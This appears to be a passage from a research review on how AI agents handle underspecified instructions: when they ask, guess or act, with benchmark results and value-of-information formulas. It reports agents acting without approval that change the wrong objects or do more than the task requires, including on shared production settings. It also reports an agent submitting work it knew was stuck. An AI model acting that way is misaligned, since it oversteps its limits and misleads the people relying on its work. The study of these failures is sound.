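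To study such mistakes, the researchers built *UnderSpecBench*, a set of 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches of code, restarting a service or silencing an alert. They based each task on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and wrote 32 versions of its instruction, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether they place the action on a contained system or a shared one where mistakes would spread. The simulated system and the correct action are the same in every version of a task.

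Five combinations of model and harness attempted every version, with no human approving their commands. A program compared the system before and after each run and checked for two kinds of mistake, both of which can occur in a single action. A *wrong-target* action changes something other than the intended object, such as a different branch. An *out-of-scope* action does more than the task requires, for example by using a command that affects more than the named object.

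Agents made at least one of these mistakes in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. Wrong-target actions occurred in 13.1 to 31.8% of all runs and out-of-scope actions in 24.9 to 44.4%. The range in the paper's abstract, 55.8 to 67.8%, covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

Accuracy depended most on how clearly the instruction identified the target. When it did so exactly, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects fit, this fell to 8.6%, and 75.1% of the actions hit a wrong target. Unclear wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the rate of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

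Acting more often produced more correct results and more mistakes. DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness acted in 83.0% of runs and asked a question in only 1.7%. It had the highest share of correct actions (36.8% of all runs), so a benchmark that scored only completed tasks would rank it first, but it also had the highest share of runs with a mistake (46.3%).

Agents were hardly more cautious when the instruction placed the action on a shared or production system, acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of runs on contained systems. Liu and colleagues similarly found that agents held back about as often on tasks that required a change as on tasks that required only information. The instructions in *UnderSpecBench* had only two levels of potential damage, so a starker warning might have had more effect.

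These rates don't predict how often accidents would happen in companies. Ji and colleagues tested agents without human approval, and a real operator would often know from context which object a colleague meant. Only one action per task counted as correct, so the scoring may have penalised some reasonable alternatives. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, and stronger models may make fewer mistakes.

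The damage also depended on what the agent could change. Agents took out-of-scope actions in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs in the seven task categories where they mostly had to change a single object, such as a branch or a stored file. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, though the researchers treat the last figure as a rough indication. In those two categories, agents changed settings that many services share, such as traffic routing, alert rules and resource limits, so a change meant for one service could affect others.

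## How much does asking recover?

Asking helps only if an agent notices the gap, asks a question that fills it, and uses the answer. In the laptop order, the assistant might not see that "usual" has two readings, might ask the manager something she can't answer, or might be told "three years" and order one-year cover anyway. Each failure produces an incorrect order, so a success rate doesn't show which skill the agent lacked.

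Researchers often express an agent's success after asking as a percentage of its success with the full brief. This can flatter the questions, because agents complete some underspecified tasks without asking anything. The share of the loss that asking recovers is a better measure:

share recovered = (A − H) / (F − H)

F is the success rate with the full brief, H is the rate with the reduced brief and no questions, and A is the rate with the reduced brief and questions. Suppose F is 80%, H is 60% and A is 70%. Asking brings the agent to 88% of its full-brief success rate, but recovers only 10 of the 20 percentage points it lost when the brief was reduced.

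### When agents have to ask

*Ambig-SWE* tested the three skills separately. The models rarely asked questions unprompted, so in the main comparison Vijayvargiya and colleagues told them that the user was holding back helpful details and instructed them to ask for those details in no more than three exchanges. One model, Qwen 3 Coder, still asked no questions until the researchers added a separate phase in which it could only ask questions.

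Answers to their questions raised the success rates of all six models, by up to 74% relative to the vague summary alone, but every model still did significantly worse than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages include the success each model had without asking, so the answers recovered a smaller share of what was lost with the vague summary.

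The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The separate tests are the study's more lasting contribution because they show that a model can be good at one of the three skills and poor at another.

### Noticing the gap

To test whether agents could detect missing information, the researchers gave each agent either a full report or a vague summary and allowed it to ask questions. They tried three instructions, ranging from a neutral invitation to ask about anything unclear to a warning that success depended on having all the relevant details. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and none of the full reports.

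Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, making the right choice in 89% of cases with the strongest instruction. It failed to ask about 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly about 3% of the full reports. Stronger encouragement did not help every model. It can change how often a model asks without making it better at recognising when it should. Llama 3.1 asked about more than 90% of the full reports under the two stronger instructions, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction. DeepSeek-V2 failed to ask about 31% of the summaries with the neutral instruction and 94% with the strongest.

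The summaries in this test obviously lacked detail, but in ordinary work an agent may not find a gap until it is halfway through a task. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around gaps of this kind, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task contains three to five gaps, which may be missing information, ambiguous requests or contradictions. In one database task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being given a definition of "quick".

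An agent can find few of these gaps by reading the task carefully at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had full access to the database tools, but 11% when it had only the task description and the question tool.

The agents ask their questions through a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool uses a language model to compare each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of these gaps, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

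This makes it possible to penalise needless questions. *Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that target a gap, and *recall* is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The benchmark combines them in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The formula gives a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. The table shows how it would score three agents on a task with five gaps. The second row is the researchers' own example.

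| What the agent asks | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions, of which 4 each resolve a gap | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 questions, of which 4 each resolve a gap | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 1 question, which resolves a gap | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |

The next table shows how four models did in the same harness, SWE-Agent. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

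| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved with the question tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
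| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

In the paper, agents succeeded on 75 to 89% of tasks with full information and 4 to 24% with the question tool, across both kinds of task. A follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), reports success rates of 80 to 90% with full information and at most about 30% with partial information and the tool.

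The scores fall so far partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps would resolve all four in 41% of attempts. So an agent can ask a fair number of good questions and still have a low success rate on this benchmark.

Ask-F1 doesn't always track success either. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models (28.2%) but solved the most tasks. Irrelevant questions reduce Ask-F1, but they don't stop an agent from finishing the task.

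Elfeki and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and found that agents do not always ask a question when they notice a problem. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models tended to go wrong earlier, forming a false belief about the task and carrying on, so the question tool made little difference to how they failed.

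### Better instructions

SWE-Agent is a research harness, so these results might not apply to commercial coding agents. *HiL-Dynamics* therefore repeated the test with several other harnesses, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both come with a tool for asking the user questions, but the agents hardly used it. Trinh and colleagues attribute this partly to harnesses that discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation.

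The researchers then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, along with a second question tool. Codex went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, but Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. Codex improved most when told that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, which raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions under the same instructions, and responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

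That rule suits *HiL-Bench* unusually well. Elfeki and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing, so an agent loses little on these tasks by giving up on finding the answers itself. In an ordinary codebase, an agent following the same rule would ask questions it could have answered by opening a file. The researchers also tried several instructions and reported the best results, which may make the gains look larger than they would be on new tasks.

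Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents are good at asking but bad at knowing when to ask. This fits the GPT models' results on the software tasks, where most questions were relevant but most gaps went unresolved. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because nearly three quarters of its questions there were irrelevant.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent explore and edit the code while a second followed its progress and looked for missing information. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair solved 69.4% of vague versions of the SWE-bench Verified software problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

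*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about this and related work, reports that in the paper's experiments Claude solved 54.8% of the vague problems without asking and 70.4% with the full descriptions. The single agent therefore recovered 41% of this 15.6-point loss, and the pair recovered 94%.

The pair was also selective about when to ask. It asked questions on 68.8% of the problems, averaging 3.1 on each. On the other 156 problems, it solved 76.9% and an agent that asked nothing solved 77.6%, a difference of one problem, so the pair had mostly refrained from asking where it didn't need help. By subtraction, on the 344 problems where the pair asked questions, it solved 66% and the agent that asked nothing solved about 44%.

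With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair reached the same overall success rate but asked many more questions. It asked questions on 87% of the problems, with an average of 8.7 on each.

At first sight, these results seem to contradict *HiL-Bench*. The table compares how much of the loss Claude models recovered in the two studies.

| Study | Setup | Full information | No questions | With questions | Share recovered |
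|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Schuster | Two agents | 70.4% | 54.8% | 69.4% | 94% |
| Edwards and Schuster | One agent | 70.4% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 41% |
| Elfeki and colleagues | One agent, database tasks | 91% | Near zero | 38% | At most 42% |
| Elfeki and colleagues | One agent, software tasks | 69% | Near zero | 12% | At most 17% |

Both can be right because the two studies left very different amounts for questions to recover. More than half of the vague problems in *Ask or Assume?* could be solved without clarification, which left only 15.6 percentage points to recover. Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, so questions had to account for almost all of the success.

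Vague software reports are also easier to recognise and repair. The whole description lacks detail from the start, and one broad question about the error may recover several details. In *HiL-Bench*, the agent has to discover several independent gaps as it works and ask a separate question about each, and it fails the task if it misses one.

Memorisation may also explain some of the agents' success without asking questions. Elfeki and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems. A model that has memorised a fix can complete a vague task without detecting that information is missing.

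Finally, Edwards and Schuster changed the system to help it notice gaps, while *HiL-Bench* mostly measured what models do with a question tool and a standard harness. Codex improved a lot with better instructions, which suggests that changing the system can help on the harder tasks too. Testing the two-agent system on *HiL-Bench* would be the most direct way to find out how much of the difference comes from the tasks, but nobody has reported that result.

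### Asking a question that fills the gap

An agent that notices a gap can still waste its question by asking for something that is already in the brief, something the user doesn't know, or something so general that the answer doesn't help. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found examples of the last two. Llama 3.1 asked whether there were any known workarounds for a bug, and the simulated user replied that it didn't have that information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know. By contrast, when Claude Sonnet 3.5 was told that a method failed on a certain kind of input, it asked which method and got the exact name.

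The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained about as much information as Qwen 3 Coder, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the agent's knowledge. It asked an average of 4.0 questions, compared with Qwen's 6.0.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) later examined which questions are most worth asking. They removed different kinds of information from software reports and recorded which tasks an agent could still solve. Information about the error, such as the message or the place where the program crashed, had the strongest association with success, followed by guidance on how to implement the repair. The differences between the kinds of information were statistically uncertain, so this ranking is tentative.

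The researchers also compared questions that could be answered from the full report with questions that couldn't. Answerable questions tended to be requests for something specific that the user could see or do, such as "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) or "Which Python version?" The unanswerable ones included "What is the middleware execution order?", which is about internal workings that most users can't observe, and "What is the optimal version?", which would require the user to solve part of the problem.

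CLARITI is a small model, trained using these findings, that asks questions before a separate coding agent starts work. GPT-5 played the user. The table shows the results on 250 underspecified problems, with the same coding agent throughout.

| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions | Share of questions that were answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
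| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| No questions, full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI's questions recovered 75% of the loss and GPT-5's recovered 69%. The difference is only three problems, so the main result is that CLARITI matched GPT-5 with about 40% fewer questions. It did so partly by using a larger share of its questions to ask about the error, about 26% compared with GPT-5's 10%.

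One problem involved unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the fault, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system's internal spacing, which a typical user would struggle to answer. On another problem, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked nothing.

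Even so, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable from the full report. Real users might know more or less than they wrote in their reports, so the share they could answer might be higher or lower.

*Asking What Matters* goes further and argues that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work by cluttering its context. Its evidence is a version of CLARITI trained without a reward for answerability. With that version's questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of problems. But 34% of those questions were answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions led the agent to solve 29.6%. Something other than answerability must therefore explain part of the poor result.

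### One message or several

How an agent groups its questions matters too. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed goals or technical requirements from short programming problems, or replaced precise terms with vague ones. It then tested eleven coding agents in conversations with a scripted simulated user.

GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, taking an average of 1.5 turns of conversation for each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, taking an average of 2.4 turns. GPT-5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message, asking about both the data type and the sort order, for instance. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type, wait for the answer, and only later ask about the order.

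The average number of turns can mislead because it counts only the requirements that the agent recovered. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, averaged just 1.6 turns but recovered only 40% of the requirements. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated a combined score, which gives a requirement 1 point if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third, and 0 if it never does. They divided the total by the number of missing requirements, which gave about 0.72 for GPT-5-Coder, 0.37 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.29 for Aider.

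This score penalises delay, whereas Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions. An agent that sent ten questions in one message could do well in *ClarEval* even if eight of them were useless.

Li and colleagues suggest that leading models have largely solved the problem of detecting ambiguity in standard tasks. In their first replies, the agents covered 77 to 87% of the key points that needed clarifying. But the instructions encouraged clarification and every problem was ambiguous, so an agent that always asked would never have been wrong to ask. The results are better evidence of what agents ask when prompted than of whether they notice gaps unprompted.

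For the laptop order, a vague question would be "Could you give me more details about the warranty?" The manager would probably answer "Just the usual one", because she thinks she has already given the details. The assistant would have noticed the gap and taken some of her time, but both warranties would still fit her answer.

A more useful question would be "The supplier offers one-year and three-year cover, and you've bought both before. Which do you want for these 20 laptops?" To write it, the assistant first has to check the supplier's options and the old orders. The manager can then answer in a couple of words without looking anything up, and either answer settles which warranty to buy. If the assistant is also missing the delivery address, it should ask for that in the same message, especially if she is about to board a flight.

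### Using the answer

There is less evidence on the third skill, because a wrong result after a good answer can have many causes. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information from their questions, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. *Ambig-SWE* takes this as a sign that models differ in how well they use answers. However, each model's success rate was a similar percentage of what it achieved with the full report, so Haiku may just have been the weaker programmer.

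Qwen 3 Coder provides a clearer example. The simulated user in that study knew which files needed changing and would name them if asked. Qwen sometimes asked for the files, received their names, and then searched the code until it found the same files. It solved 52.4% of the problems where it had this information and 55.4% of those where it didn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% with the information and 37.9% without. Because the models chose when to ask, neither difference cleanly measures how much the file names helped, but the repeated searches show that Qwen did not make full use of them.

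Being able to ask questions did not reduce the number of steps either. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged about 65 in both cases.

*ClarEval* provides little evidence about this skill. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the ambiguous problems, and 89.0% after the researchers supplied the missing information themselves. The difference is therefore an upper limit on what questions could recover, like the estimates from unanswered questions in *AM-Bench*.

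The two-agent system in *Ask or Assume?* came within about a percentage point of its success rate with full descriptions, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have used most of the answers well. Asking earlier may have helped. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, the pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. By then, an agent may already have based its repair on a wrong guess.

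## When is a question worth its price?

A question takes up the manager's time and may delay the laptop order. Guessing avoids both problems, but a wrong guess may do far more harm than asking. In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning a fact before acting. An agent should ask when this value outweighs the time and delay involved in asking.

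The simplest version needs three quantities. The agent's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess loses L, and a question costs c. An agent that guesses loses (1 − p)L on average. An agent that asks and gets a correct answer loses only c. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the purchasing agent is 70% sure that "the usual warranty" means three years. A wrong warranty would cost the company $1,000, and a question would cost $50 in time and delay. Guessing would cost $300 on average (0.3 × $1,000), which is $250 more than asking. All the laptop figures here are illustrative.

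In the table, each row after the first changes one of these figures, and each change is enough to make guessing the better choice.

| Situation | p | L | c | Average loss from guessing | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 70% | $1,000 | $50 | $300 | $250 |
| Past orders nearly settle the matter | 96% | $1,000 | $50 | $40 | −$10 |
| The supplier will change the warranty for a small fee | 70% | $100 | $50 | $30 | −$20 |
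| Waiting for an answer means missing a discount | 70% | $1,000 | $400 | $300 | −$100 |

The agent should stop asking once p reaches 1 − c/L, which is 95% with the original figures. If a mistake cost $100,000, the threshold would be 99.95%. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed level, say 90%, will ask too often when mistakes are cheap and too rarely when they are expensive. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that current agents may hardly weigh the stakes.

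The rule assumes the answer is right. If the manager's answer leads to the right order only 90% of the time, asking gains (0.9 − 0.7) × $1,000 − $50 = $150. If she replies "just the usual one", the agent has spent $50 and learned nothing. In a chain, the agents in between can make a question more expensive and its answer less reliable. If nobody can answer, the agent has to choose among its other options.

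The arithmetic is easy, but the agent has to estimate p and L itself. An overconfident agent that puts p at 97% expects to lose only $30 by guessing, so it doesn't ask. If p is actually 70%, guessing loses $300 on average.

### Counting the user's effort

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the rule into a procedure that a language model can carry out during a task. The model first lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then finds the action with the best expected result, whose value is V(now). For each question it might ask, it predicts how likely each answer is, revises its probabilities as if it had received that answer, and finds the best action again. The average of those results is V(after). The net value of a question is

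V(after) − V(now) − c

where c stands for the user's effort. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts as soon as no question has a positive one. To keep the list of answers short, it asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

For the laptops, V(now) is −$300, V(after) is zero, and the net value is again $250. The longer formula is useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose missing cover would cost $1,000 and unneeded cover only $200, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager wants one year. Ordering one-year cover loses 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 on average, and ordering three-year cover loses 0.6 × $200 = $120. Three-year cover is therefore the better guess, even though the manager is more likely to want one year, and a perfect answer is worth $120. A question about who will use the laptops would be worth nothing if the agent would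 place the same order whatever the answer.

The researchers tried the procedure on online shopping, flight choices and two guessing games. In one game the agent identified an animal for a reward of 1, and in the other it diagnosed a patient for a reward of 10. They compared the procedure with several alternatives, including one that stopped asking once the model reported a set level of confidence.

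In one pair of examples, each question carried a penalty of 0.05, and the confidence-based agent was set to stop at 90% confidence. In the medical example, it stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, while the value-of-information agent asked four more and correctly diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, at only 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The confidence-based agent asked 17 questions to reach the same answer.

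The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores when the researchers varied the penalty for asking a question. Each score combines the results of the two games, minus the penalties.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

The alternatives had an advantage, because the researchers tried nine settings and kept the best one for each cost. Even so, the agent must have overestimated the value of its questions to lose at 0.20, because with accurate estimates, an agent that follows the rule should not do worse on average than one that never asks. The model's probabilities are a likely cause. Dong and colleagues found that they matched the model's actual accuracy reasonably well for animals and less well for diagnoses.

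The user's effort is also only a setting in these experiments, which involved no people. Every question carries the same penalty, although a tenth interruption probably annoys people more than a first. The value of c also doesn't account for the less careful checking that Zheng and colleagues observed after clarifying questions.

### Choosing which blank to ask about

Agents usually act by calling tools. In each call, the agent names the tool and fills in its *parameters*, such as the quantity, delivery address and warranty. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses these parameters to decide what to ask. The aim is to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions.

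The agent treats a parameter that already has a value as certain. If a parameter is blank and has n possible values, the agent assigns each a probability of 1/n. It multiplies these probabilities to get the chance that a completed form is right. For example, if a laptop order has two possible warranty terms and four possible delivery offices, there are eight possible orders, and the agent has a 1/8 chance of picking the right one. Learning the office leaves two possible orders and raises that chance to 1/2, a gain of 3/8. Learning the warranty term leaves four and raises it to 1/4, a gain of only 1/8, so the agent should ask about the office first.

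The formula is easy to compute, but it leaves out L. It treats every wrong order as equally bad, even if the company could fix a wrong address with a phone call but not a wrong warranty. It also gives the remaining values equal probabilities, even when past orders favour one of them.

The penalty for asking is just as simple. The agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for each earlier question about the same parameter, so the first question about any parameter carries no penalty. It acts once the best remaining score falls below a tenth of the agent's current chance of being right. The penalty discourages repetition but doesn't account for the burden of interrupting someone.

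The 2025 preprint of the paper reports results on simulated tasks such as booking travel and editing documents. On ambiguous requests, an agent using the formula with GPT-4o made 59.7% of the required tool calls correctly and asked 1.4 questions per task. An agent with the same parameter descriptions in its prompt but no formula got 55.7% right and asked 2.6 questions. The main benefit was therefore fewer questions. Part of that reduction came from the penalty, which cut the number of questions by 18 to 27% in a smaller test and hardly affected accuracy.

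When the request already contained everything it needed, the agent should have asked no questions. It still asked an average of 1.1, about half as many as the other agents.

### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Both of these methods treat the agent's action as final, but in practice the manager may be able to correct a wrong order. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in the calculation. Its agent, REVOIR, simulates both a question followed by an answer and an action followed by a correction, then picks whichever has the higher expected value after costs.

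Suppose the supplier allows free changes for a week and a correction would take $60 of the manager's time. If the agent orders three-year cover and flags its assumption, the average cost is 0.3 × $60 = $18, which is less than the $50 for a question. If the agent guesses silently, the manager has no reason to look for a mistake, so the average loss stays near $300. If there is a one-in-five chance that she overlooks the flag, the average cost of a flagged guess rises to 0.3 × (0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $1,000), or about $74, and asking is cheaper again.

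The researchers compared REVOIR with other methods on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user. Using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, they tested each method first with the agent's answer treated as final, and then with the user allowed to correct it. REVOIR was the only method that asked fewer questions when corrections were allowed, and the only one whose total of questions and corrections fell.

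They also compared REVOIR with two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not doing so affects the result. With GPT-5.4 mini and final answers, those methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. This would happen if some of their questions settled points that didn't affect the answer.

In a second test, agents planned cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but with about one eleventh as many questions.

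Giving a model more time to reason did not replace this calculation. GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its accuracy did not improve consistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning mainly to write a better answer and did little to consider whether to ask.

### Several agents, one manager

So far the manager has had only one question to answer. If she has several agents, each question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has one task with one missing detail, and some work that doesn't depend on it. In each period the agent can search old records for the detail, do some of the other work, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and then carry on. She is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. Delays,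 searches, questions and answers all carry a penalty, and the aim is to keep the total low.

An agent's first decision is how long to search before asking. Let r be the probability that the detail is in the records, and s the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

r × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − s)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the detail is in the records, the agent misses it k times, and the agent finds it on the next search. The denominator is the probability of k failures, either because the detail isn't there or because the agent missed it each time. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. The chance falls to 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two. Each failure makes it more likely that the detail was never in the records, so at some point the agent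 should stop looking.

That point depends on how much a successful search would save. Suppose the agent has no other work and has already sent its question, and the manager is available half the time. It can expect to wait two periods. If each period of delay counts as a loss of 1 and her answer as another 1, finding the detail saves 3. If each search counts as a loss of 0.1, the agent should keep searching while the chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 0.033. In this example, it should stop after five failed searches.

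Wang and colleagues show that an agent can be better off asking its question sooner, even when it has plenty of other work to do. In one of their examples, the records contain the detail half of the time, and a single search settles whether they do. The manager is again available half of the time. A search costs 0.1, and the cost is 1 for sending a question, for answering it and for each period of delay. An agent that asks first still searches if the manager is unavailable, and withdraws its question if it finds the detail. Working through the model with these figures gives the following average costs.

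| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has other work, it can do that work while it waits for the manager's answer, whereas a search would take time from it. An assistant that still has to collect laptop quotes should therefore send its warranty question first and collect the quotes while it waits. Asking first saves the agent time, but it takes more of the manager's attention because the chance that she has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. How rarely an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses her time.

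Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are waiting, no urgency score calculated from each task alone can always pick the best one to answer first. Their example has three tasks.

- Task A is urgent, and its missing detail is probably in the records (75%).
- Task B is less urgent, and its detail is probably not there (10%).
- Task C is the least urgent, and only the manager can supply its detail.

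If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for B. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first, for 7.36 compared with 7.65. A's agent can search in the meantime and will probably succeed, which would free her to answer C next. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each task alone could not change their order.

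Finding the best plan for a large group of tasks takes too much computation, so the researchers propose an approximation. They calculate the exact cost of each task alone and of each pair of tasks that share the manager. The extra cost of sharing is the price one task's question imposes on the other. If the manager is available half the time and two tasks with no other work both need her, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so at a delay cost of 1 per period, the price is 2.

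In tests on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the method's cost averaged 0.07% above the best possible and was well below the costs of three common rules.

| Rule | Average saving from the new method |
|---|---|
| Never search, and ask about the most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 30.6% |
| Do the other work, search once, then ask | 28.7% |

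Most of this saving doesn't come from coordination. The researchers also tested a policy that planned for each agent as if it had the manager to itself, and the new method's average saving over that policy was only 1.1%. Coordination mattered more in larger groups, where the average saving reached 12.1% with 48 tasks. With only a few agents, sensible choices by each one between searching, working and asking seem to matter more than coordination.

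In a smaller trial, language-model agents chose suppliers for simulated purchases while a script played the manager. The new method had the lowest average cost, or tied for it, in all four settings. The agents made no mistakes, including when judging whether a document contained the missing detail.

The model assumes that, for any agent, every answer is right and every successful search finds the correct detail. In practice, a search might find the wrong one, such as the warranty for a different kind of laptop in an old purchase order. The model also assumes that an agent never acts on a guess, so it helps to decide between searching and asking but can't replace the comparison between asking and guessing. Finally, it assumes that the probabilities are known. When the researchers understated the manager's availability by 20 percentage points, the average cost was still within 1% of the lowest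 possible, but in the worst case it was about 10% higher.

### Early or late

In this model, a late answer adds waiting time but is as useful as an early one. In real work, a late answer may be less useful because the agent has already built on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on the value of a late answer. If a share C of the work that depends on the missing detail is done and can't be undone, the answer is worth at most (1 − C) times its value at the start. For example, if the laptop answer was worth $300 at first and half of that work is done and can't be undone, the answer is now worth at most $150.

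To measure the effect of timing, the researchers ran up to four models on 84 underspecified briefs from *LHAW*, for more than 6,000 runs in all. The agents could not ask questions, but a message from the user supplied the missing information at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the steps that the model needed with the full brief. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

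| Benchmark and gap | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer | Full brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
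| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal helped almost as much as a full brief. An answer that came 30% of the way through the run had lost most of that benefit, and one that came at 70% made no difference. These tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so an agent that starts with the wrong tools soon uses up much of the run. Answers about inputs lost their value more gradually. The constraint results on this benchmark can't show whether timing matters, because agents did no better with the full brief than with no answer.

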